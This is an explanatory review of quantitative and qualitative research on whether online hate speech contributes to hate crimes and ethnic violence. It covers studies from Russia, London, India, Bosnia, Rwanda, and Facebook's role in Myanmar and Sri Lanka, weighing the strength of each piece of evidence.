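One reason may be that few people in the less nationalist cities were ready to attack anyone, whatever they read or whomever they met online. Another may be that nationalists in the more nationalist cities could find more allies nearby. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that social media turns ordinary users into attackers wherever it spreads.

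SOVA's records could be misleading if SOVA learned of some crimes only because people discussed them on VK. Cities with more VK users would then appear to have more hate crime. Bursztyn and colleagues could not test this directly, but they expected the bias to be worst in small cities, which have few local journalists. When they left out smaller cities, the estimates grew but were no longer statistically significant. The effect also did not increase as VK spread, which it should have done if VK were only making crimes more visible.

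The researchers also looked at hate crimes from 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had any effect, and found no significant positive link with later VK use, even in the most nationalist cities. This is reassuring, but SOVA's records for those years are incomplete. The number of Durov's fellow students also predicts VK use only moderately well, which can make estimates of this kind unreliable. The researchers report confidence intervals designed for that situation.

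Evidence from the United States is similar. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) estimates Twitter's effect using the fact that the platform gained many of its early users at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2007. After the 2016 presidential primaries, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose considerably more in counties with heavier Twitter use. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the effect of Trump's tweets came from places that already had nationalist groups. Hate crimes also increased in the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims, but so did mentions of Muslims on cable news, which may also have contributed.

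### Hateful tweets and recorded crime in London

The German and Russian studies measured platform use. *Hate in the Machine* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2019) measured hateful posts directly and compared them with crime in the places where people posted them. The study divided London into 4,720 small census areas and covered eight months between August 2013 and August 2014.

The study used 21.7 million tweets with a known location. A classifier flagged 294,361 of them (1.4%) as hateful towards black, Middle Eastern or Muslim people, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.69. The threshold for counting a tweet as hateful was fairly low, since annotators labelled the training examples by whether they were "offensive or antagonistic" about race, ethnicity or religion. The Metropolitan Police supplied records of 6,572 racially or religiously aggravated offences.

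Areas with more hateful tweets had more of these offences, after the researchers accounted for unemployment, education, age and ethnic composition. The link also appeared when they compared each area only with itself in other months, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between neighbourhoods.

One model estimated that each additional hateful tweet multiplied the number of harassment offences by 1.004. The article describes this as a 0.4% increase for every 100 tweets, but that is the increase for one tweet, and the increase for 100 would be about 50%. The stricter comparison of each area with itself gives a smaller increase of about 10% in offences of all kinds for every 100 tweets. The average area had eight hateful tweets a month, so doubling that number would be associated with less than 1% more crime.

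Williams and colleagues do not claim that the tweets caused the crimes. Their models match tweets and offences from the same month, so an attack could have prompted the tweets. The models also have no equivalent of the German week effect, so trigger events that affected all of London could explain some of the link, although the researchers describe the association as independent of such events.

Location is another problem, because a busy shopping street has more people to tweet, more potential victims and more police officers, while someone who reads a hateful tweet may live in another city. When the researchers accounted for the total number of tweets, the link weakened, which suggests that the number of hateful tweets partly reflected how busy an area was. They also excluded four areas with extreme values, including one at Heathrow Airport and one in Westminster.

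After a widely reported attack, victims may be more willing to contact the police, and officers may be more alert to signs of prejudice. Police-recorded hate crime could therefore rise along with hateful tweets even if the number of offences stayed the same.

### The wider research

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, examined 55 studies published up to the end of 2021. It included a meta-analysis, which combines the results of multiple studies into a single estimate.

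In one review, people exposed to more hate in the media were more likely to behave violently offline. The link was d = 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.61), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. This is usually considered moderate, but it rests on only two studies, both correlational. The reviewers also preferred simple correlations that did not account for other differences between people. The link may arise because violent people seek out hateful material, or because the same friends introduce someone to both hateful material and violence.

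The review found no clear direct effect on hate crimes in particular areas, but it had little evidence on the question. Only six of its 55 studies analysed online comments or geographic areas instead of individuals. The finding does not necessarily contradict the German and Russian results, because a combined average can hide an effect that exists only in some places. In Russia, the average effect across all cities was also unclear, although the effect in the most nationalist cities was large.

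The finding on violent behaviour comes from research comparing individuals, while the one on hate crimes comes from research comparing places. Neither is strong enough to outweigh the outage study or the VK study, which were designed to deal with confounding, but the review does show how little other evidence supports those two studies.

### Persuasion, approval and coordination

Online hate could lead to violence by persuading people to dislike a group, by convincing those who already dislike it that others approve, or by helping willing attackers find each other. Each of these mechanisms would call for a different response. Removing hateful posts might reduce persuasion, for example, but would do little about attackers who plan in private messages.

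There is good evidence that exposure to hate speech can change attitudes. Madriaza and colleagues combined eight experiments and found that exposure made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative (d = 0.41). It did not increase support for political violence.

Bursztyn and colleagues also looked for persuasion by surveying 4,447 people in 124 Russian cities in 2018. Because people may hide their prejudices, the survey used a list experiment. Half of the respondents saw four statements unrelated to ethnicity, and the other half saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.00 for the shorter list and 2.38 for the longer one, about 38% of people must have agreed with the extra statement, but nobody would know which people did.

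In the actual study, the lists implied that about 38% agreed with the statement. When the researchers asked the people who had seen the shorter list directly, 33% agreed. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the list-based estimate by about 9.5 percentage points. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, which is implausibly large. By the same formula, doubling the number of users would add about 66 points and bring the total to over 100%.

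In the German results, attacks rose and fell from week to week, which slow changes in attitude cannot easily explain. Müller and Schwarz suggest that hostile posts prompt some people who are already close to violence to attack. The tone of the posts may be part of the reason. In a 2020 revision, they found that right-wing social media posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports.

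The evidence on approval is mixed. In Germany, the link with attacks was stronger where AfD page users received more likes and comments. Likes can make people feel that others share their views, but they may also just reflect more time spent on Facebook in those places. In Russia, the gap between hidden and admitted hostility was wider in cities with more VK users. People there were apparently more prejudiced but less willing to say so, whereas they should have been more willing if social media had made prejudice respectable.

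Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a model in which social media pushes people towards both extremes, so someone who expresses hostility to minorities meets stronger disapproval from the other side. Such hostility could still meet with approval within a closed group, where a member might hear only from people who agree. The survey measured what people would admit to a researcher, not what they would say to other nationalists on VK.

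Coordination matters most for attacks that need more than one person. If 1% of a city's residents would be willing to join an attack, the chance that two residents who meet at random are both willing is 1 in 10,000. If 2% are willing, the chance is 4 in 10,000. Online groups let willing people find each other without relying on chance, and the more willing people a city has, the more likely a contact lives nearby. A summary of the research in FREE Policy Briefs suggests that social media might also make it easier for people to ask about others' views or reveal their own.

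The Russian records fit the coordination explanation. VK's additional effect in nationalist cities was especially strong for crimes with several perpetrators. It was also significant for ethnic hate crimes committed by one person, so coordination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The German results fit less well. Müller and Schwarz found a significant link with arson, assault and property damage but not with incidents at demonstrations, which are the events most likely to need organising. Neither team had messages in which attackers made plans, so the evidence for coordination is mainly the number of people who took part.

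## Does online speech drive ethnic violence in divided societies?

Online speech probably contributes to some ethnic violence, but there is little quantitative evidence that it is a main cause. In India, attacks on religious minorities were more common after days when a Hindu nationalist slogan was popular on one social network. In Bosnia and Cyprus, when people stopped using Facebook for an experiment, their opinions of other ethnic groups did not improve. The best evidence that media can increase mass killing concerns a radio station in Rwanda, but the station accounted for only a small part of the violence.

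### A Hindu slogan and attacks on minorities in India

In *Online speech and communal conflict*, Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025) analysed 22.4 million posts on Koo to see whether they predicted attacks on Muslims and Christians. Koo, an Indian social network similar to Twitter, ran from 2020 until its owners announced its closure in July 2024. It became popular with Hindu nationalists, especially after the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) endorsed it on 9 February 2021 during a dispute with Twitter.

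The researchers did not try to identify hate speech. Koo posts averaged only 134 characters and mixed several languages, so they considered hashtags easier to classify accurately than whole messages. They chose two expressions with opposite associations:

- "Jai Shri Ram" means "Glory to Lord Ram". Many Hindus use it as a peaceful expression of faith. It became more divisive after 1992, when Hindu activists demolished the Babri mosque, which they believed stood on Ram's birthplace. Attackers have since used the phrase as a battle cry.
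- "Kabir" is the name of a 15th-century saint whose ideas are compatible with both Hinduism and Islam. People invoke Kabir to call for harmony between the two.

Users spelled both hashtags in many ways. To find the variants, the team trained a word embedding, a model that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. They took the ten nearest neighbours of each hashtag and discarded those that did not fit the meaning. For each day, they counted the posts containing each set of hashtags, plus the likes and shares of those posts, and divided the total by all Hindi-language activity on Koo.

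The record of attacks came from Documentation of the Oppressed (DOTO), an Indian non-profit that collects accounts from victims and local media. DOTO listed 99 incidents between 1 September 2020 and 13 February 2022 in the ten states of the "Hindi Belt", where most people speak Hindi. Most incidents DOTO records are physical attacks, but it also includes harassment and some hate speech.

In simplified form, the preferred model is:

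attacks in a state today = β₁ × yesterday's "Jai Shri Ram" share + β₂ × yesterday's "Kabir" share + state effect + week effect + controls + error

The state and week effects serve the same purpose as the municipality and week effects in the German study, and the week effect helps account for COVID lockdowns. The controls cover internet outages and relations between India and Pakistan.

Schutte and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.163 and β₂ at −0.489, both statistically significant. They do not convert these estimates into numbers of attacks, but a rough conversion is possible if the shares run from 0 to 1. The ten states together had about one attack every five days. If the slogan's share of activity rose by one percentage point, the model would predict about 0.016 more attacks the next day, or about 9% above the average. A one-point rise in the "Kabir" share would predict a fall of about 26%,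 but a rise of that size would be more unusual because "Kabir" was the rarer hashtag.

The result for "Kabir" is less secure. It was not significant in the simplest model or when the researchers extended the period to December 2022, for which they had incomplete data. The result for "Jai Shri Ram" held in nearly every version, including those that averaged posts over the previous two to seven days.

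Several tests support the view that the posts contributed to the attacks. Attacks did not predict later use of the hashtags, so the posts were probably not just reactions to violence. Hashtags about cricket, which is also popular in the region, did not predict attacks. The link between both expressions and attacks appeared only after the BJP endorsed Koo, when more of the likely attackers would have been using it.

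But the hashtag shares were measured across the whole network, so every state had the same value on a given day. The researchers therefore could not do what the German and Russian studies did and compare places with more and less exposure. They relied on timing, which leaves other explanations open. On the eve of a Hindu festival, for example, more people might post "Jai Shri Ram", and the next day's processions might pass through Muslim neighbourhoods and lead to fights. The week effect would not remove a change that lasted only a day or two, and the cricket test would not detect it.

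The researchers also used internet outages to test the link between the hashtags and attacks, as the German research had done. They excluded shutdowns that the authorities had ordered to calm unrest, because these would coincide with violence for other reasons. The link disappeared as outages affected more districts in a state.

This gives some support to the causal explanation, but there were only 99 attacks in total, and probably few took place in states with many outages. The link may therefore have lost statistical significance simply because there was too little data to detect it. The researchers also checked whether outages reduced activity on Koo, but the estimate was so imprecise that it gives almost no information (−129, with a standard error of 1,592).

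Schutte and colleagues accept that a study of this kind cannot prove causation. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Schutte works, went further in its press release, describing the posts as "hateful" and stating that the absence of internet access "effectively halted this cycle" of posts and violence.

Most of the "Jai Shri Ram" posts were positive messages about a shared identity, and the researchers do not consider them hate speech. If such posts do encourage attacks, a platform could enforce its hate speech rules perfectly and still leave them up. Deleting every post with the phrase would mostly silence people who were expressing their faith. Mjelva, Schutte and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Beyond Hate Speech* that rumours can raise tensions without being hate speech. Their evidence comes from a survey experiment with 3,075 Hindu social media users, which measured resentment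 rather than violence.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to use a platform or stay off it, so that festivals and news affect users and non-users equally. They cannot ethically or practically wait for participants to commit violence, so they measure attitudes instead.

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked some Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts from 7 to 14 July 2019. Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war there in the 1990s, and the week included the annual commemoration of the genocide of Bosniaks at Srebrenica. People discuss the war more then, and some Serb politicians deny that the genocide happened. The researchers expected a week off Facebook to improve users' attitudes towards other ethnic groups.

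They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, choosing people who followed at least one news or political page and rarely or never used Twitter or Reddit. They randomly assigned 556 people either to leave Facebook or to keep using it as usual. A program checked twice a day that the profiles of those assigned to leave were still inactive. In the end, 353 people completed the study, of whom 159 had left Facebook and 194 had stayed. About 59% of them identified as Bosniaks, 16% as Serbs, 7% as Croats and 13% as "Bosnian".

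The final survey measured attitudes to other ethnic groups in five ways:

- how warmly participants felt towards them
- how much social distance they wanted to keep
- how willing they were to cooperate with them
- what character traits they thought they had
- how they thought those groups saw their own

The people who left Facebook had attitudes 0.24 standard deviations worse on the combined index. If scores were normally distributed, the average person who left would rank just above the 40th percentile of those who stayed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.45. Most of the difference came from warmth and willingness to cooperate, while views of the other groups' character hardly changed. Leaving also reduced anxiety by 0.37 standard deviations and knowledge of the news by 0.27.

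Asimovic and colleagues think the explanation is what people did instead. Those who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, who in much of Bosnia are of the same ethnicity. On Facebook, they might still have seen a former classmate from another group, or a friend arguing with one, and the three groups easily understand each other's language. Leaving Facebook worsened attitudes in the more ethnically homogeneous towns and had no effect in the more mixed ones.

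The researchers also read posts from leading news pages to check whether Facebook had simply carried messages of reconciliation that week, and found that most posts emphasised divisions between the groups. Participants who stayed on Facebook may therefore have seen divisive news, yet they ended the week with better attitudes than those who left.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result, and they had not originally planned to compare towns. The experiment also cannot show whether Facebook improved the views of those who stayed or a week of family conversation worsened the views of those who left. More people also dropped out of the group told to leave, where about 60% of those emailed instructions completed the study, compared with 75% in the group told to stay. The people who dropped out were similar on the characteristics the researchers measured,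 but they may have differed in other ways.

*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) reports a second experiment with the same design in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country. It found no significant overall effect on attitudes. Among the participants from 2021, the effect depended on the ethnic mix of their offline contacts, as it had in Bosnia. Because this pattern appeared in only one part of the sample, it supports the contact explanation only modestly.

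An experiment in Israel, *Outgroup Avoidance* (Weiss, Siegel and Scacco, 2026), gives another reason for caution about online contact. For 14 days, the researchers placed posts by Palestinians in the Facebook timelines of Jewish Israelis. Participants did not change their attitudes to Palestinians, and later looked at slightly less Palestinian content. But reading strangers' posts is different from staying in touch with acquaintances, so this doesn't rule out the Bosnian explanation.

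The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people in a divided society do not become steadily more hostile the more they use Facebook, but they are much weaker evidence about violence. Asimovic and colleagues point out that people who use Facebook to spread hatred would probably not volunteer for a study run by an American university. If a platform made 99 people in 100 slightly friendlier and persuaded the other one to join a mob, average attitudes could improve while violence became more likely.

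Larger experiments may give more precise answers. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, by Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, describes one planned in 23 countries, and the journal *Nature* has accepted the design in principle. *Deactivation Experiment*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, projects a sample of over 8,000 people, who would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The outcomes include attitudes between groups and exposure to online hostility, but not violence.

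### Radio before social media

Radio is easier to study in one respect, because hills and distance determine who can receive a signal. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used this fact in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) to examine Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that encouraged Hutus to kill Tutsis during the Rwandan genocide. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive RTLM clearly while another nearby could not.

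Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with better and worse RTLM reception, allowing for differences in terrain and location, and measured participation by the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes. He estimated that the station accounted for about 10% of the violence, or 51,000 perpetrators. RTLM increased killing by both militias and ordinary civilians. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, so the broadcasts could lead people who had not heard them to join the killing. This indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

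Good reception does not show that people listened to RTLM. Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of participation because they depended on witnesses who survived and were willing to speak. Hills affect radio reception but also other factors, such as how easily militias can reach a village, so the result depends on how well the controls account for terrain.

Earlier research by the political scientist Scott Straus gave radio a smaller role. *Online speech and offline violence* (Stremlau, 2022) describes how Straus interviewed dozens of people involved in the violence and compared the timing of broadcasts with the timing of attacks. He concluded in 2007 that radio alone could not explain why most of the violence started or why most perpetrators took part. In his account, radio prompted a small number of people and incidents, and reinforced messages that many people were also receiving in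 other ways.

The two accounts are partly compatible. If RTLM was responsible for 10% of participation, most perpetrators would have taken part without it. The accounts differ on the size of the remaining effect, since 51,000 people is a large number. Perpetrators may not know or admit what influenced them, so interviews could understate radio's effect. The village comparison avoids that problem but cannot show what any individual heard or why they acted.

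Neither result transfers easily to social media. RTLM broadcast during a genocide that the state was organising, when militias were already active and people could expect to kill without punishment. The same broadcasts in peacetime might have had much less effect. A social network also carries messages from many sides, including warnings to potential victims and appeals for calm.

*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), by Stefano DellaVigna, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues, examines Croatian villages near the Serbian border after about a decade of peace. Some villages could receive Serbian public radio, which was meant for listeners in Serbia. Many Croats tuned in, mostly for the non-political programmes, and also heard nationalist content.

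Villages that could receive Serbian radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more graffiti offensive to Serbs. In a laboratory experiment, hearing Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs. These results suggest that one group's nationalist speech can increase hostility on the other side, an effect researchers would miss if they studied only the speaker's supporters. However, votes and graffiti are much less serious than killing, and the study does not show that the radio led to violence.

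### The sceptical case

Stremlau, who heads a media law and policy programme at the University of Oxford, thinks many claims about social media and violence are too simple. In *Deciphering Digital Hate*, a review of research on Africa, Stremlau, McGeer and Straub found limited evidence of a direct link between online speech and offline violence. They conclude that longer-term historical and economic factors often drive conflict, and advise caution in blaming online hate speech.

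According to Stremlau's 2022 essay, the review team searched for research from the previous ten years and found more than 25,000 texts, but only about a dozen met their criteria. Almost all of these assumed that communication technology has a great and growing influence on African societies. They generally argued that mobile phones and internet access were leading to violence, but did not make clear how.

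Another sceptical argument, made by Stremlau, is that audiences do not simply absorb a message and act on it. In Somalia, warlords have run radio stations, and media have been part of the conflict for about 30 years. Online hate speech is abundant there, and platforms do little to moderate it. Stremlau argues that Somalis have learned to ask who owns an outlet and what its owner wants. Someone who knows that a station belongs to a rival warlord may treat its report of an imminent attack as propaganda.

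People can also take a different message from the one a speaker intended. Before Ethiopia's 2005 election, the government gave opposition parties time on state radio. According to research that Stremlau cites, many farmers paid less attention to the arguments than to the government's willingness to let its enemies criticise it in public. They concluded that it must be weak and would soon lose power, and they did not want to be on the losing side. Someone who analysed only the words of the broadcasts would have misunderstood why they changed people's behaviour.

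Stremlau also warns against theories from people who take an interest in a country only once it is at war. Outsiders can easily collect posts from abroad, but they need much longer to understand an old dispute over land or political exclusion. In Ethiopia, the history they neglected includes the conquest of the Oromo peoples and earlier wars in Tigray. An analyst who has millions of posts but doesn't know about these disputes may well overestimate how much the posts matter.

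Stremlau thinks that the platforms moderate content in African languages badly and give too little attention to countries where they make little money. But Stremlau also argues that better moderation is not a solution to the conflicts themselves.

The sceptics are right that the evidence is thin, but that does not show the effect is small. Only about a dozen publications were good enough or relevant enough to include, too few to settle the question for a continent. In Somalia, for example, the effect of online speech is unknown because good research is lacking.

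Historical causes and online speech can also both contribute to the same violence. The Kelsh and the Dovari, the imaginary groups who share a town, would have the same history and land dispute in a quiet week as in a violent one. Their history could explain why the town was at risk, but not why the market burned on a particular Friday. A rumour on Facebook might explain the timing, but so might a real killing or an order from a militia commander. If the killing or the order was the trigger instead, the sceptics would be right about this town.

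The point about experienced audiences has a similar limit. Twenty men who believe the petrol story are enough to burn a house, even if most people in the town recognise propaganda.

### What the data could miss

Records of violence are poor in many divided societies. DOTO lists 99 incidents over more than 17 months in ten states, including Uttar Pradesh, which has over 240 million people, so it must be missing many attacks. Schutte and colleagues used DOTO because the better-known conflict databases often miss attacks with few victims and do not consistently record the victims' religion.

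If attacks were missing at random, the estimates would mainly be less precise. The greater danger, as with the Russian records, is that online activity affects which attacks get recorded. Local journalists may be more likely to report an assault in which the attackers shouted "Jai Shri Ram" when the slogan is popular on social media.

Studies of public posts also miss private messages. The kidnapping rumours that led to mob killings in India spread on WhatsApp, where researchers cannot see most messages, and a study of public posts on Koo would not have included them. Researchers might therefore find no link between public posts and violence because the dangerous messages were private. Or they might find a link because members of a private group planning an attack also posted slogans in public. Those posts would help predict the attack, but deleting them would not prevent it.

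Researchers can sometimes study private messaging without reading the messages, by changing what people receive. In an experiment described by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants in Brazil reduced their exposure to possible sources of misinformation on WhatsApp before the 2022 presidential election. They remembered fewer of the false rumours in circulation, but their beliefs were not significantly more accurate and they were no less polarised. The experiment lasted only a few weeks and was not about ethnic conflict.

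Average effects can also hide differences between places, as they did in Russia. In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen (2021) estimated Facebook's effect on conflict in Myanmar using a sudden change in the platform's availability and local differences in mobile phone coverage. Facebook reduced conflict on average, but the results suggest that inflammatory content may have escalated it where ethnic tensions were particularly high.

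Rare events are even harder to detect. Suppose a country has 200 divided towns, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an online rumour leading to a massacre of 500 people. Online rumours would cause an average of 100 deaths a year across the country. But researchers who followed 50 of the towns for two years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no massacre, and might reasonably report that online rumours had no effect on deaths. If they saw one massacre, they would estimate five deaths per town per year, ten times the true average.

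## What part did Facebook play in Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia?

Facebook carried incitement against minorities in all three countries and left some of it up after people complained. There is less evidence that its ranking software spread the incitement further, and nobody has shown how much of the violence would have happened without the platform. In Myanmar, the army organised the killing and would probably have carried it out anyway. Facebook may have made more difference in Sri Lanka, where crowds attacked Muslims after rumours, and in Ethiopia, where posts denounced a professor three weeks before gunmen murdered him.

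### Hosting, amplifying and failing to remove

People who blame Facebook may mean that it hosted hate speech, amplified it or failed to remove it. A platform hosts a post when someone publishes it there. It amplifies the post when its ranking or recommendation software shows it to more people than would otherwise see it. It fails to remove the post when the post breaks its rules but stays up, most clearly after someone has reported it.

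Suppose the Kelsh shopkeeper publishes the petrol post on Monday. If Facebook showed posts in the order people wrote them, 3,000 people would see it by Friday. But the post attracts angry comments, which the software treats as a sign of interest, and 20,000 people see it. A Dovari neighbour reports it on Tuesday, when 4,000 people have seen it, but nobody takes it down. Amplification accounts for 17,000 of the readers, and the failure to remove the post accounts for 16,000. Most of these are the same people, so adding the figures would count them twice. Neither figure measures how many readers joined an attack because of the post.

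A saved copy of a post is enough to prove that Facebook hosted it, and a copy with a record of an earlier complaint can prove that Facebook failed to remove it. Proving that Facebook amplified the post is harder because outsiders can count shares and comments, but usually only the company can tell how often its software showed the post to people who did not follow the page.

### Myanmar before 2017

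The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The army drove hundreds of thousands of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and again in the early 1990s. In 2012, violence between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. Only about 1% of Myanmar's population used the internet then.

Mobile phones became cheap in Myanmar from 2014, and Facebook spread with them. In July 2014, the nationalist monk Wirathu shared a false story on Facebook about Muslim men raping a Buddhist woman in Mandalay. Two people died in the riots that followed. Calm returned after the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, so it is unclear whether the block helped. The riots gave Facebook a warning three years before the worst violence.

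### What UN investigators concluded about Facebook

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, ARSA, attacked police posts in Rakhine. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers burned villages and killed and raped civilians. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate senior officers for genocide.

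The Mission's main report deals with Facebook in one short paragraph. It describes the platform as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users knew no other part of the internet, and calls the company's response slow and ineffective. The Mission did not find that Facebook had caused the violence, but called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to discrimination and violence. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

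In March 2018, while the investigation was still going on, the Mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, used a much stronger phrase that is now better known. He told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He added that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. The paragraph in the report is more cautious, but campaigners still often quote the earlier phrase as the UN's finding, as the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an internet rights network, does in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

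The Mission placed much more emphasis on Myanmar's authorities. They had denied that the Rohingya existed as a people, associated them with terrorism and warned repeatedly about their birth rate. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, posted similar messages on his own Facebook page. On 21 September 2017, while Rohingya were fleeing, he wrote that the "Bengali population exploded", using a name for the Rohingya that implies they are foreigners.

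### The army's hidden pages

The army also published propaganda under other names. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) collects evidence for criminal courts. Its report *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 pages that were active between July and December 2017. Most had no visible connection with the army, and some covered celebrity news and popular culture. The Jakarta Post (2024) reports that investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on these pages. That is about 57 a day across the 43 pages.

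The pages often shared creators, administrators or editors, and sometimes published identical material within minutes of each other. Pages also posted from internet addresses that the military used, according to a news agency report in Dawn. Facebook has said that it gave the IIMM data it had preserved in 2018, which probably helped investigators find out who ran the pages.

This is strong evidence that the army ran a hate campaign on Facebook before and during the killings. Removing individual posts would not have been enough, because a reviewer looking at one post on a celebrity page could not have known that an officer had written it. Facebook had the account records needed to find the network, but it did not take the pages down until August 2018. It removed six pages for involvement in human rights violations and 37 for misrepresenting who ran them.

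The number of posts does not show how much the campaign contributed to the violence, because the army's planning may have led to both.

### Two Burmese speakers and two kinds of text

In August 2018, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school published an investigation of anti-Muslim posts on Facebook in Myanmar. The posts called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists, and urged readers to shoot them. Some had been up for as long as six years, although Facebook's rules prohibited comparing ethnic groups to animals. Reuters found that in early 2015, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

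Human review of a reported post did not guarantee a sensible decision. The Intercept (2018) quotes the UN Mission's account of trying to protect a human rights defender whom a post had denounced for allegedly cooperating with the Mission. Users had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and several commenters wanted him dead. The Mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. The Mission also emailed the company but got no answer. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the Mission found a contact there, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months afterwards.

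Burmese also posed a technical problem. Computers store text as numbers, and most of the world uses the Unicode standard to decide which number represents which character. Most people in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font that assigned some of the same numbers to different characters and stored characters in a different order. The same insult could therefore look identical on two phones but be stored as different numbers. Software that had learned the Unicode version would miss the Zawgyi one unless another program converted it first, and the conversion could introduce errors.

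Simple word bans led Facebook to remove harmless posts. In 2017 it began removing posts that contained *kalar*, a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian origin, but the same syllables occur in the Burmese words for chair and chickpea.

The encoding problem made automated detection difficult, but it does not excuse Facebook's decisions on the posts that people reported, since a Burmese speaker with a suitable phone could read either encoding.

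### Facebook's answer and the argument about ranking

When the UN Mission published its report in August 2018, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act" (Opinio Juris, *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, 2018). It also commissioned an assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy on business and human rights. When it published the results, Facebook (2018) agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers and had begun moving users from Zawgyi to Unicode.

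BSR agreed with the UN Mission that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to cause violence, but said the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, which is a reason for caution, but BSR's conclusion on this point was no softer than the Mission's.

Facebook's admission concerned moderation. For years it had described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). Amnesty International (2022) rejected this description in *The Social Atrocity*, arguing that Facebook ranked posts to keep people engaged, and that its software therefore promoted hateful posts because they provoked many reactions. In Amnesty's view, Facebook contributed to the harm through its product's design as well as poor moderation,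 and owed the Rohingya compensation.

The argument is plausible, and some of the company's own researchers shared the concern. In a 2016 internal presentation, they concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, but they were studying political groups in Germany. Amnesty also cited a company document about a video of Wirathu. Most of the video's views came from people who had watched something else and then had it suggested to them by Facebook. This is direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it concerns one video, and the document dates from after the 2017 killings.

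To measure amplification in 2017, researchers would need to know how many people saw anti-Rohingya posts because of Facebook's ranking, and how many would have seen them without it. Facebook has not published those figures. Amnesty International's claim about violence is also more limited than some headlines imply. In one passage, it argues that the volume of hate speech created "a significant risk" of violence, which could be true even if the army would have carried out its operation anyway.

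Facebook's moderation in Myanmar has improved since 2017 but still leaves up some hate speech that users report. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* assessed 232 hateful posts. Half disappeared during the study, but most of the rest stayed up even after the researchers reported them and appealed. Some users may have deleted their own posts, so Facebook may have removed fewer than half.

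### Myanmar without Facebook

Myanmar's army had a long record of attacking civilians. Its "Four Cuts" strategy, which the UN Mission traces to the 1960s, involved burning villages to deprive armed groups of food and recruits. The army had expelled Rohingya twice before Facebook existed. In 2017 its commander described the "Bengali problem" as unfinished business, which suggests that he already wanted to remove the Rohingya. Without Facebook, the army could still have justified the 2017 operation through television, newspapers and sympathetic monks.

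Facebook is more likely to have affected civilians. The UN Mission found that some civilians acted with the security forces, and hateful posts may have encouraged them or made their neighbours less willing to object. Propaganda may also have made the expulsion less politically damaging within Myanmar. No one has measured either effect. However, Rakhine was one of the tensest places in Myanmar, and Tähtinen's estimates suggest that Facebook may have escalated conflict in such areas.

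Faster removal might still have protected individuals. The man the Mission tried to help received death threats and would have been safer if Facebook had removed the post after the first report.

### Sri Lanka in 2018

In March 2018, Buddhist crowds from the Sinhalese majority attacked Muslim homes, shops and mosques around Kandy in central Sri Lanka. APC reports that three people died, 20 were injured and 232 homes were destroyed. Hostility to Muslims had been growing for several years.

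Two events preceded the riots. In Ampara, in the east, a crowd attacked a Muslim restaurant because of a false story that the owner was putting sterilisation pills in food for Sinhalese customers. Similar claims had circulated on Facebook. Near Kandy, Muslim men beat a Sinhalese lorry driver after a traffic dispute, and he died of his injuries. Social media can quickly spread rumours like the sterilisation story, but people in Kandy would have heard about the driver's death without Facebook.

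As the attacks spread, the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It also declared a state of emergency and sent in troops, so this block is as hard to evaluate as the one in Mandalay.

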